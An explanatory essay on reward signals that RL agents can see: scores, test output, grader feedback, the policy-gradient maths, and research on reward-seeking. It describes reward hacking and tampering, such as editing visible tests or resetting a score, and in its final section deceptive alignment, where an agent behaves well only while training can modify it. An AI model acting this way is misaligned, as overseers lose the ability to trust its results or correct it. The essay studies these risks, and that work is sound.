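# Reward Signals That Agents Can See: Game Scores, Test Results and Grader Feedback

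## How reward signals reach an agent during an episode

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a number called the reward measures how well the attempt went, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In most training set-ups, the reward goes to the training algorithm, and the agent need not have access to it. Many agents can nevertheless see something close to it, such as a score in the corner of the screen, the output of a test run or a grader's comment. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, observe that deployed agents increasingly work with a balance, a score or a dashboard of business targets in front of them. AI safety researchers worry that such an agent will learn to pursue the number and neglect the task. Whether it does depends partly on what the agent can see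 and when.

### One episode, step by step

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) reproduces a run from ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science tasks. The agent must find a living thing and move it to a yellow box. It starts in a foundry, goes outside, finds a baby wolf, picks it up and carries it through the kitchen and hallway to the living room, where the box is. This takes thirteen actions.

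The *policy* is the trained system's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed so far. Here its inputs are lines of text such as "The door is now open", and its outputs are commands such as "go to outside". An *episode* is a single attempt at a task, after which training assigns credit. In this game, it is the whole run from the first look around the foundry to the last move. The *grader* is the program, model or person whose judgement sets the reward, in this case the game's scoring program. The *reward* is the number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour.

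The published run lists the reward in a separate column, as a running score. The score is 0.17 when the agent gets outside, jumps to 0.67 when the agent focuses on the wolf, and reaches 1 when the wolf is in the box. The game's messages contain none of these numbers. "The door is now open" appears four times. The score rises from 0 to 0.08 the first time and stays at 0.75 the other three times, so the message alone doesn't show whether the score changed.

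Whoever writes the program between the environment and the agent decides whether the agent sees the score. In *Learning to Present* (2026), a slide-making agent's environment returns an observation, a reward and an end-of-episode flag after every action, a convention that comes from the software library Gymnasium. The language model inside the agent reads a short text made from the observation, which covers whether the last tool call succeeded, what it returned, the phase of the work, the current and target number of slides, and the turns remaining. The text leaves out the reward, but adding one line to its template would include it.

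### Where the reward goes in training

The mathematics of the standard method, called policy gradient, makes the separation exact. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sets it out for language models. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy $\pi_\theta$ then gives the whole response the probability

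$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each factor is one decision, the choice of the next token. Everything on which that decision can depend stands to the right of the bar: the prompt, and the tokens already written. The reward is not there. It turns up in the rule for changing the weights. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and the direction in which to move the weights is

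$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big].$$

The sum is the direction that would make this response more likely, and the reward $r(x,y)$ multiplies it. A large reward produces a large step in that direction, a reward of zero produces no step, and a negative reward produces a step in the opposite direction. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training with random rewards, which uses the same procedure and formula. While a model is writing a response, nothing in its input indicates whether the reward will come from a checker or be random.

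An agent that acts over many steps also reads text or images from outside, and these join the history on which its decisions are conditioned. A *visible signal* is anything in the agent's input during an episode that shows, estimates or partly determines the reward. With a visible signal, the reward still multiplies the update, but the history also contains a copy or an estimate of the reward, so the agent's next decision can depend on it.

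*Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, says that in ordinary training the policy chooses each action independently of the reward, which only improves the policy between actions. The essay infers that the reward cannot be the policy's own objective, since nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. That inference depends on the standard arrangement, as the essay partly acknowledges by adding "standardly, at least". A reader asked in the comments what would happen if the agent did have access, and compared this to a little light at the edge of human vision that comes on whenever we do something that increases the number of our descendants. The reader guessed that an agent with such a light would judge better which actions were promising, and would also be more inclined to interfere with the light.

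### Signals that come too late

Another participant objected that training may compute the reward only at the end of an episode, when it is too late to show it to the agent. The reader with the light had been thinking of rewards that build up during play, like a video-game score, and agreed that a display would be little use to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because it would read zero until the last move. But this reader expected advanced agents to collect reward many times in an episode, especially as episodes got longer. The objector was less sure, having been surprised to learn that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had trained on a single reward at the end of each game. To get around the problem, the objector suggested stringing several episodes together and showing the agent, during the later ones, what it had earned in the earlier ones.

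A signal that appears after the last action of an episode cannot guide any action in that episode. It can guide actions in later episodes only if it stays in the agent's memory. A coding agent that runs some tests halfway through its work, however, gets an estimate of the grader's verdict while it can still change its work.

Researchers had already built agents with that kind of memory. In *RL²* (2016), the agent is a recurrent network, whose internal activations carry information from step to step, and its input includes its last reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights change only once every K episodes, while the activations adapt throughout all K. Because training maximises the reward over the whole set, it favours exploring early and exploiting what the agent finds later. For a language model, the equivalent memory is the text still in its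 input, or a file of notes it can reopen. If a grade from the first task is still there when the second begins, the model can act on it. If the system clears the text between tasks, the grade can influence later behaviour only through the weights, as happens in ordinary training whether or not the agent sees the grade.

### The kinds of visible signal

The table lists the main ways a reward signal enters the agent's input. The answers in the last two columns depend on the set-up.

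| Signal | When it arrives | How closely it matches the reward | Whether the agent can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the pixels | Throughout play, after each scoring event | Closely if training uses the game's score; loosely if the designers reward something else | By playing, or by exploiting a bug in the game |
| Last reward as an input | One step after the action that earned it | Exactly, for that step; it leaves out rewards still to come | Only by changing the reward itself |
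| Test output | Whenever the agent runs the tests | Exactly if the same tests decide the grade; partly if other tests do | Often, if it can edit the tests or the program that runs them |
| Grader's comment | After a draft or a turn, or after the end | Roughly; the comment may dwell on things that the number ignores | By writing what the grader likes to read |
| Reward model's number | After a draft, if the system passes it back | Exactly if the same model sets the reward; otherwise it is an estimate | By exploiting the model's errors |
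| Grading rule in the prompt | Before the first action | As closely as the description is true and complete | Usually not; the text is already there |

A reward model is a trained model that scores outputs. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, distinguishes scores from written critiques. It also distinguishes using either one to update the model's weights from using it to refine the output directly, without training. If the model is asked to revise its answer in light of a critique, the critique has to be in its input. An agent can therefore see a grader's judgement in one system but not in another that uses the same grader.

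There is some disagreement over whether agents can manipulate test results. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly) and similar checkers as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". That is fair when the model only writes an answer and the checker runs elsewhere. It is a much less safe assumption when an agent works in the same folder as the tests, and *Steering RL Training* mentions earlier experiments that gave a model incorrect unit tests to see whether it would tamper with them. For coding agents, it therefore helps to distinguish *visible tests*, which the agent can read or run while working, from *hidden tests*, which the designers withhold and use only for grading.

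A reward can also be visible without being displayed, a case the table omits. The textbook's *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning* introduces an agent as "observing its state and receiving rewards", and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a "received" reward can mean two things. In the first, the reward is in the agent's observation or the agent can compute it from the observation. In the second, an outside observer supplies the reward as an additional number.

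How much of its reward an agent could compute varies by task. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports figures for two standard tasks. In Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target, a network given the current observation and action could account for 99.98% of the variation in reward. In LunarLander, where a small craft has to land, the same information accounted for only 29%. That rose to 97% when the network also received the next observation and the researchers removed the final step of each episode. On that step, the agent loses 100 points for crashing or gains 100 for coming to rest, and the environment determines both from internal physics engine flags that the agent does not observe.

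A *redundant signal* adds nothing to what the rest of the input already shows about the reward. A score counter added to Reacher would be nearly redundant. The opposite extreme is a *decisive signal*, which the agent needs in order to tell which action will be rewarded. For example, if a game rewarded the left door in some episodes and the right door in others, and only the score counter showed which, an agent that ignored the counter could only guess.

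The last row of the table differs from the others because the model never sees a score. The prompt in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* hints that an odd number will earn reward, which contradicts the direct instruction. The model therefore has information about the reward rule but none about how well it is doing. "Visible reward" could refer to this kind of hint or to a running total, so it helps to ask which is meant. "Hidden" is also ambiguous. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test environments a performance function, hidden from the agent, that the experimenters use to measure whether the agent keeps to the intended safe behaviour. This function is separate from the reward, so hiding it does not determine whether the agent can see its reward.

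### Using, pursuing and tampering

Suppose a student prepares for a chemistry exam on a website that shows her a practice score after every question. The score drops whenever acids come up, so she rereads the chapter on acids. By definition, she is *using* the signal because her actions depend on it, regardless of her purpose.

The student then notices that the site repeats the same forty questions, so she memorises the letters of the correct options. Her score rises, but her chemistry doesn't improve. She is now *pursuing* the signal, which means acting to raise or satisfy it even where this fails the intended task. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) opens with the teacher's version, "teaching to the test".

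*Reward tampering* means that an agent changes the reward, its display or the process that computes it, instead of doing the task. A student tampers in the same way if she gets the teacher's password and edits the answer key. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* draws two paths from an agent's actions to its reward. The intended path runs through the state of the world that the designers care about, and the other runs through the reward function.

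For most of the term, nobody could tell from the student's behaviour whether she was using the score to help her learn or pursuing it for its own sake. Rereading the chapter on acids raises her score and teaches her chemistry, so she would do it even if she cared only about the number. Her behaviour reveals her motive only when raising the score and learning chemistry require different actions, as with the repeated questions.

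*Reward hacking* means getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend, so whether a behaviour qualifies also depends on which score determines the reward. If a student's practice score goes towards her grade, memorising the letters is reward hacking. If only the exam counts, she loses reward by pursuing the practice score, like a coding agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Training would strengthen the habit in the first case and weaken it in the second. Similarly, tampering with the total on the screen does nothing for her grade if the school computes the grade from its own records.

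Tampering usually has a downside as well, since she answers no questions while she is working on the password. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, describes tampering with a reward function as an investment that an agent makes for later gain. His guest was discussing a training scheme that removes the incentive by not passing later rewards back to the earlier action. Under such a scheme, stealing the password earns no credit from the high scores that follow, unless the overseer approves of the theft itself.

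*Reward-seeking* means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether as an end in itself or as a means to something else. A visible signal is only one possible source of these beliefs. For example, a student who has heard that the examiner likes long answers may write them without ever seeing a mark.

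## How training teaches an agent to use a signal it can see

Policy-gradient training treats a visible signal, such as a score display, like any other part of the agent's input. If actions chosen by reading the display earn more reward than the agent's other actions, training strengthens the agent's reliance on it. The agent doesn't need to be told what the display means.

### The update with a signal in the input

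At step $t$, let $z_t$ be the visible signal and $h_t$ the rest of what the agent has observed so far. The direction in which training moves the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)\Big].$$

As in the earlier formula for language models, the reward scales an update that would make the chosen action more likely. The choice now also depends on the signal, and the *return* $G_t$, the total reward from step $t$ onwards, replaces the reward for the whole response.

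*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives the version above by proving that rewards received before an action have, on average, no effect on the update for that action. An earlier reward can therefore appear in $z_t$ and help the agent choose an action, but only rewards received after the action determine whether training strengthens that choice.

The policy gradient formula doesn't include how the environment produces the signal. *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments* (2018) explains that the environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's weights. Training can therefore make an agent rely on a display without any model of how the display works.

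Suppose an agent can take one of four shortcuts, A to D. Only one of them earns a reward in each episode, and a display shows its letter. In one episode the display shows C, and the agent takes C and receives a large reward. The training update makes the agent more likely to take C when the display shows C. It probably also makes the agent somewhat more likely to take C whatever the display shows, because some of the weights it changes affect the choice regardless of the display. In later episodes, though, C usually brings no reward, so the general preference for C gets little reinforcement, whereas the rule "take the letter shown" is reinforced every time the agent follows it, whichever letter that is.

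### What a signal is worth

The value of a signal is the best expected reward an agent could get with it, minus the best it could get without it:

$$\text{value}(Z) = \max_{\pi(a \mid h, z)} \mathbb{E}[R] \; - \max_{\pi(a \mid h)} \mathbb{E}[R].$$

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call an observation "material" if removing it lowers the best result an agent can attain. Having the observation can't lower that result, because the agent could always ignore it. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) makes the corresponding point about perfect information.

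Suppose an honest action always gives a reward of 4, while one of the four shortcuts, chosen at random each episode, gives 12 and the other three give nothing. An agent that guesses among the shortcuts averages 12 × ¼ = 3, so without the display its best policy is to act honestly and get 4. With the display, it can get 12 every episode, which is 12 − 4 = 8 more.

If the display is right with probability $q$, following it earns $12q$ on average. That beats the honest action only if $12q > 4$, so the display has to be right more than a third of the time. A display that is right 30% of the time still carries some information, since a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, but the information doesn't help the agent because the honest action still earns more. Choosing a shortcut the display doesn't show doesn't help either. If the other three are equally likely to be correct when the display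 is wrong, choosing one of them earns $4(1-q)$ on average, which is never more than 4.

### Why reliance starts slowly

Even when reading a display is worth 8 points, an agent still has to learn to use it during training. Suppose the display is perfectly reliable and the agent chooses only between the honest action and the shortcut. The agent follows the display with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, where the logit $\ell$ is a single adjustable number.

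When the agent follows the display, it earns 12, and the update pushes the logit up by an amount proportional to $12(1-p)$. When it is honest, it earns 4, and the update pushes the logit down in proportion to $4p$. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell} = p \cdot 12(1-p) - (1-p)\cdot 4p = 8\,p(1-p).$$

In the gradient $8p(1-p)$, the 8 is the value of the display. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the agent almost never follows the display, because training then has few successes to learn from. The gradient is about 0.08 at $p = 0.01$ and 2 at $p = 0.5$, about 25 times as large. With a step size of 0.1, applying the average update at each step raises $p$ from 1% to 50% in about 137 steps, and the first 65 of those only raise it to 2%.

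If the display is right with probability $q$, the 8 becomes $12q - 4$. At $q = 0.5$, training strengthens the habit a quarter as fast as it does with a display that is always right. When $q$ is below one third, the gradient is negative and training weakens the habit.

This calculation leaves out an earlier difficulty. An agent that tries shortcuts without reading the display earns 3 on average, less than the 4 it would earn honestly, so training discourages shortcuts until the agent starts matching its choice to the display. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows how long training can stay stuck in this way. In a problem with three actions, it compares two starting policies that gave 94% of the probability to the same action but split the rest differently, 5% to 1% or 1% to 5%. The policy was close to optimal after 100 updates from the better start,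 but from the worse one it first moved towards a suboptimal action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) attribute such delays to actions that do worse than average. Each failure reinforces the action the policy already prefers and can at first make the best action less likely. Their alternative gives more weight to actions that are both surprising and better than average, and they prove that in simple choice problems it keeps the policy from getting trapped near a bad starting point. So how soon an agent learns to read a valuable display depends on the training algorithm as well as the display.

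### When the wording already reveals the payoff

Now suppose that the action descriptions change each episode and reveal the rewards, as in "Take shortcut C, which gives 12 today". The agent can get the best result, 12, by reading the descriptions, with or without the display, so the display is now redundant and its value falls from 8 to zero.

Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a "response incentive" only if every optimal policy responds to it. The display here has no response incentive, because one optimal policy reads only the descriptions. But another optimal policy reads only the display, and it also earns 12 in every episode. The lack of a response incentive means that an agent can act optimally without responding to the display, but it doesn't predict which optimal policy training will find.

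Training could favour the display if it is a stronger input to the network than the description. In a simple example, an agent has one weight for "the display shows this action" and another for "this action is rewarded according to the description". Both weights start at zero, and the two cues always agree in training. If the display's input is three times as strong, each update changes its weight three times as much. That larger weight then multiplies the stronger input, so the display contributes nine times as much to the decision. If the cues ever disagree, the agent follows the display, even though an optimal policy would gain nothing from it.

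Image and vector classifiers also tend to rely on cues that are easy to pick up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) independently varied how well a feature predicted the answer and how available it was to the network, and found that networks sometimes relied more on an available feature than on a more predictive one. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks relied more on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time than on one that was right 90% of the time but required combining several inputs. These networks learned from correct answers rather than from rewards, so the results are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

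More data can sometimes stop a network from relying on a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that networks move from a simple feature to a complex one when the gain in accuracy justifies the extra complexity. But if the display is always right, reading the descriptions never improves accuracy. On their account, more training of the same kind would therefore not lead the network to switch.

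*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) tests the idea by training language models on questions with an annotation pointing to an answer. The more reliable the annotation was in training, the more often the models later followed misleading ones. Models trained with annotations that were always right followed misleading ones almost every time. On a set of common-sense questions, these same models still answered well when the annotation was missing, so a test that only removed it would have missed their dependence on it.

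The annotation's name also affected how often the model followed it. A model trained on annotations labelled as reward followed the cue most when the label was a word related to reward, less when it was "Temperature" or the nonsense word "Florp", and least when it was "Cost". Models may already be disposed to follow things called rewards, or this model may simply have learned the habit from the word "Reward" and carried it over to similar words. The comparison used only 300 questions and one training run.

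Reinforcement learning can also produce this kind of dependence. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents to use tools such as web search and code execution. The training prompts contained superficial cues. When the cues later appeared in tasks that didn't need the tools, unnecessary tool use rose by up to 39%, but only in agents that had already learned to use the tool reliably. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since an update can tie a cue to an action only if the agent is already taking the action and earning reward from it.

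### Feeding the last reward back to the agent

Some designers give an agent its reward as an input because they want it to use the information. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, training produces an agent that can learn a new task from a few attempts. *RL²*, described earlier, works this way, and so does the system in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). After each action, the reward goes both to the training algorithm, which adjusts the weights, and to the network, as part of its next input.

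Wang and colleagues tested these networks on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. In one version, one arm paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The better arm changed from episode to episode, so the weights couldn't store the answer and the agent had to try an arm and see what happened. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input but still used it for training, performance fell to chance, even on this easy version.

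A harder problem had eleven arms and five pulls per episode. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the good arm, so 0.2 meant arm 2. An agent that couldn't see its rewards could do no better than choose among the first ten arms, averaging 1.4 per pull and 7 per episode. An agent that could see them could pull the eleventh arm first, for 0.55 on average, and then the good arm four times, for an average total of 20.55, which is 13.55 more per episode.

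Wang and colleagues' agent learned this strategy. Its first move gave up immediate reward for information, and it then used the reward it saw to decide what to do for the rest of the episode.

*RL²* uses the same arrangement over several episodes of one task and clears the network's memory only when the task changes. In small mazes, successful routes took about 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, although the agent sometimes failed to use the target location it had already found and searched for it again.

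The bandit results in *RL²* also show that an agent can have useful information without learning to use it well. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the trained agent earned about 439. The Gittins index, a strategy that mathematicians worked out for such problems, earned about 464, and random choice earned 250. The same kind of network did as well as the Gittins index when it was trained to imitate it, so the network was capable of using its rewards better than reinforcement learning had taught it to.

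Giving agents their past rewards as input has become fairly common. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions in a footnote that its agents receive past actions and rewards because this generally helps when they can't observe everything relevant. *Reward as Observation* (2026) trains agents that observe only the reward. An agent moving on a flat surface, for example, can work out where it is from how the reward changes as it moves. The method needs rewards that vary throughout the space. If the reward comes only at the goal, the agent has no information to guide it for most of the journey.

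In all these systems, reading the reward is part of doing the task well. They show that training can teach an agent to use a reward signal, but not that the agent would follow the signal against its designers' intentions.

### Learning a preference that no signal reveals

A visible signal isn't always necessary. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI company secretly rewarded a language model for using an arbitrary word. The total reward was

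$$r = (1-w)\, r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{word}},$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ measured how well a response met the instructions in the prompt, $r_{\text{word}}$ depended on whether the planted word appeared, and $w$ set the balance between them. The company calls the first part the "visible reward" because the prompt states the task's criteria. The model saw no score for either part, and the prompt never mentioned the planted word or its reward.

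In one set of runs, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote stories about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 training steps.

| Planted word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
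| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The model learned even the rarest word, but slowly. At a batch size of 128, a word that appears in 0.16% of stories turns up in about one batch in five, and a batch without it contains no evidence that the word is rewarded. When the word does turn up, its story scores better than the others in its group, and training makes the word more likely. Prime Intellect also tracked the planted word "silver" in more structured writing tasks. Word reward varied most within a group when "silver" appeared in 34% to 58% of responses, close to when its use rose sharply. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the display example is likewise largest when $p$ is one half.

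Unlike the four-shortcut example, the experiment rewarded the word "Tuesday" in every episode of that word's run, so the weights could store the preference. An optimal policy with no display would already use the word every time, so a display showing that the word was rewarded would have no value by the definition above. Likewise, if shortcut C always gave a reward of 12, an agent could learn to take it without seeing a display. A decisive signal supplies information that changes between episodes, so an agent can still learn what stays the same when the signal is hidden.

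A display could still have shortened the slow early phase of learning, because a model told that "Tuesday" earns points would probably use the word more often from the start. Prime Intellect found that a model can learn an unstated preference, but didn't test how much faster it would learn if told.

The reward for the ordinary task also affected how quickly the model learned to use the planted word. In the structured tasks, "silver" reached half the responses after 38 steps when the model got task reward only for passing every check, which it almost never did. It took 47 steps when the only check was so easy that the model passed it from the start, and 77 when the task reward was the average over seven checks and the model could steadily improve. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the planted word has more influence on training when the task reward offers little room for improvement.

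Another case comes from a deployed product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The instructions OpenAI quotes for the personality call for playful language but don't mention creatures. The habit also grew in training samples without those instructions, and OpenAI suspects that later training on model-written text reinforced it. Because this wasn't a planned comparison, the causes are harder to separate than in the planted-word runs.

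### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines four terms that are useful for these cases. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the agent's performance. It is *revealed* if the agent would learn the behaviour at above-chance rates, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. It is *pursued* if the agent behaves that way.

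With the four shortcuts, choosing the rewarded one always earns more than being honest, so the incentive is present with or without a display. Without the display it is hidden, because no amount of training lets the agent pick the right shortcut more often than chance. The display reveals it. An agent that follows the display only 1% of the time has hardly begun to pursue the incentive, although training is moving it in that direction. An incentive can also be revealed without a display, as the incentive to write "Tuesday" was. "Pursued" describes behaviour here, so an agent can pursue an incentive without caring about a number on a screen.

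A change in the training method can also reveal an incentive. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but a full point less on the next turn. The agent observes nothing, and training credits each action only with its immediate reward, so the agent should learn to defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward function was the same and they still observed nothing.

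The researchers mostly hid the incentive again by moving the agents between copies of the game, so that one agent's cooperation benefited whichever agent came next. This method did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had produced larger shifts in what users wanted to read.

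## Whether using a signal turns into pursuing it

The argument that using a visible signal leads an agent to pursue it depends on conditions that many training set-ups don't meet.

### The argument, premise by premise

Imagine a cleaning robot that earns one point whenever a piece of rubbish drops into its bin. A display on the bin shows the running total, and the robot's camera can read it. The designers want a clean floor. The argument that the robot will come to pursue the total goes like this:

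1. The total is a ready-made feature. The robot can read it off the display, whereas it has to work out from the camera image how clean the floor is.
2. The total predicts reward at least as well as the state of the floor does.
3. Where a higher total and a cleaner floor require different actions, training strengthens the actions that raise the total. For example, the robot could empty the bin onto the floor and earn the same points again.
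4. Training therefore produces a policy that favours the total over the floor.

The total is easy to read, and the classifiers described earlier often relied on the easiest cue available, but raising the total is much harder than reading it. The robot still has to find rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin, so a policy directed at the total needs all the skills of a policy directed at rubbish, plus a link between rubbish and the number. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training tends to develop the parts of a policy that depend on few others before the parts that depend on many, and that an agent may therefore pursue a stand-in for the training objective before the objective itself. Here the stand-in is putting rubbish in the bin, which in turn raises the total, so the same reasoning suggests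 that the robot would learn to pursue rubbish first.

A running total is also of limited use for predicting reward. It records past points perfectly, but a total of 40 doesn't help the robot find the forty-first piece of rubbish, while the camera image might. A display that shows the rewarded shortcut is more useful because it helps the agent choose before the reward arrives. When a signal only approximates the reward, as visible tests do if hidden tests decide the grade, doing the task properly can predict reward better than the signal does.

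As for the third premise, training strengthens actions that raise the displayed total only if the reward depends on that total. If the training program keeps its own count, the reward depends on that count instead. Even when the displayed total and the reward agree, training can't strengthen the trick of emptying the bin until the robot has tried it.

Suppose the robot does try the trick, and the trick becomes common. The robot may have learned a general rule, "do whatever raises the number", or only a narrow habit, "empty the bin when it is full". A robot that never looked at the display could learn the narrow habit just as easily. The conclusion depends on the robot learning the general rule, and the premises don't establish that training would produce it.

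### When both goals lead to the same behaviour

Now suppose that the bin stays locked throughout training, so the only way to earn a point is to pick up rubbish from the floor. A policy directed at the floor and a policy directed at the total then choose the same action in every situation that arises. With $z$ for the signal and $h$ for the rest of what the robot has observed, as before,

$$\pi_{\text{floor}}(a \mid h, z) = \pi_{\text{total}}(a \mid h, z)$$

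for every $h$ and $z$ that occur in training. The two policies produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, so they earn the same expected reward.

To see what training does with them, let the robot follow the total-directed policy with probability $p$ and the floor-directed one otherwise. A single logit $\ell$ sets $p$, as in the earlier display example. The gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell} = p(1-p)\,(J_{\text{total}} - J_{\text{floor}}),$$

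which is zero when the expected rewards are equal. However long training lasts, reward gives it no reason to prefer either policy.

If the designers leave the bin unlocked in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, and emptying it earns $\Delta$ extra points, the gradient becomes $p(1-p)\,\varepsilon\Delta$. With 8 extra points in one episode out of a hundred, the gradient is a hundredth of that for the perfectly reliable display. At the same step size, raising $p$ from 1% to 50% takes about 13,500 steps, compared with about 137 for the display. Rare divergence can still determine what the agent learns, because large training runs take many steps.

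When the gradient is zero, reward doesn't favor either policy, so which one the robot learns depends on other influences, such as the starting weights and how strongly each input feeds into the network. The robot may therefore not end up caring about the floor. The two policies could behave very differently in a home where the bin has no lock.

Designers can try to determine which goal an agent learns by adding training situations in which the goals conflict and only pursuit of the intended one is rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this is demanding in general, because training would need such a situation for every rival objective that is easier to find than the intended one. If ease depends on description length, an objective that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter descriptions, and each further bit doubles that number. When the agent can see a reward signal,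 designers can at least name that rival in advance.

### Absorbing an objective or pointing to it

Hubinger and colleagues mainly discuss trained systems that themselves search for actions that serve some objective. They call such a system a *mesa-optimizer*, and they call the objective that training selects for the *base objective*. They distinguish two ways a system could come to contain the base objective.

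In *internalization*, training changes the weights until the system's own objective matches the base objective. A robot trained on cleaning floors for long enough might internalize that objective, and would then keep cleaning if somebody unplugged the display.

In *modeling*, the system learns about the base objective as part of its knowledge of the world, and it can get this information from its input. How it uses this knowledge depends on its own objective. Its objective may be to achieve whatever it believes the base objective to be, which Hubinger and colleagues call *corrigible alignment*. Or it may have a different objective and use its knowledge of the base objective only to get through training.

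A visible signal makes pointing easier because the weights need only store a rule such as "do what raises this number", and the input supplies the details. Sometimes no other arrangement can work, as with the four shortcuts. But the agent then points to a display rather than to the task, so its behaviour changes if the display breaks or somebody changes what it shows.

A visible signal can also hinder absorption. One online essay imagines aliens who train a captive human to predict alien text, adjusting the human's brain after every wrong answer, but carelessly leave the answer key in view. The human copies the key and makes almost no mistakes, so the aliens rarely adjust the brain. Training therefore leaves the copying in place and teaches the human very little about the alien language, which the aliens discover only when they put the human to work without the key. Similarly, when an agent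 earns full reward by reading a signal, training has little left to improve.

The more alarming possibility is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with a different objective behaves well because it expects that training would otherwise modify it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that a robot visits five times. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two visits can lead to modification. If the robot goes to B on the first visit, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two visits, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the remaining three.

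This requires the robot to have an objective that extends across updates to its weights, to know something about what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. A visible signal helps only with the second condition. The robot can learn a good deal about the base objective from a score that rises at corner A, but the score doesn't give it long-term plans of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that programmers may want to limit a system's access to information about the base objective. They doubt how far this is possible, since many advanced systems will have to work where such information is easy to find. Even if its score were hidden, a program that forecasts technology shares, for instance, might learn about its own situation from the data about AI that it needs. A sufficiently advanced system might also work out what training selects for from the kinds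 of task it receives, or from what it finds itself good at.

### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning generally will not produce agents whose main goal is reward. He describes reward as shaping an agent's decision-making by strengthening whatever thoughts and choices came before it.

Turner's example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". The person becomes more likely to visit the shop again. If the thought had been "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the same process would have made the person more concerned with reward. But the process doesn't create that thought, and Turner sees no reason to assume the person already had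 it.

He then imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot may come to understand that the button strengthens its behaviour. That doesn't give it a reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened only its concern with rubbish. The robot might even avoid pressing the button, since doing so would gradually make it care about something else.

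Turner disputes the common argument that training must select for agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, Turner argues, but did not produce animals that care mainly about doing so. Training also selects for everything that accompanies reward. As with the locked bin, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

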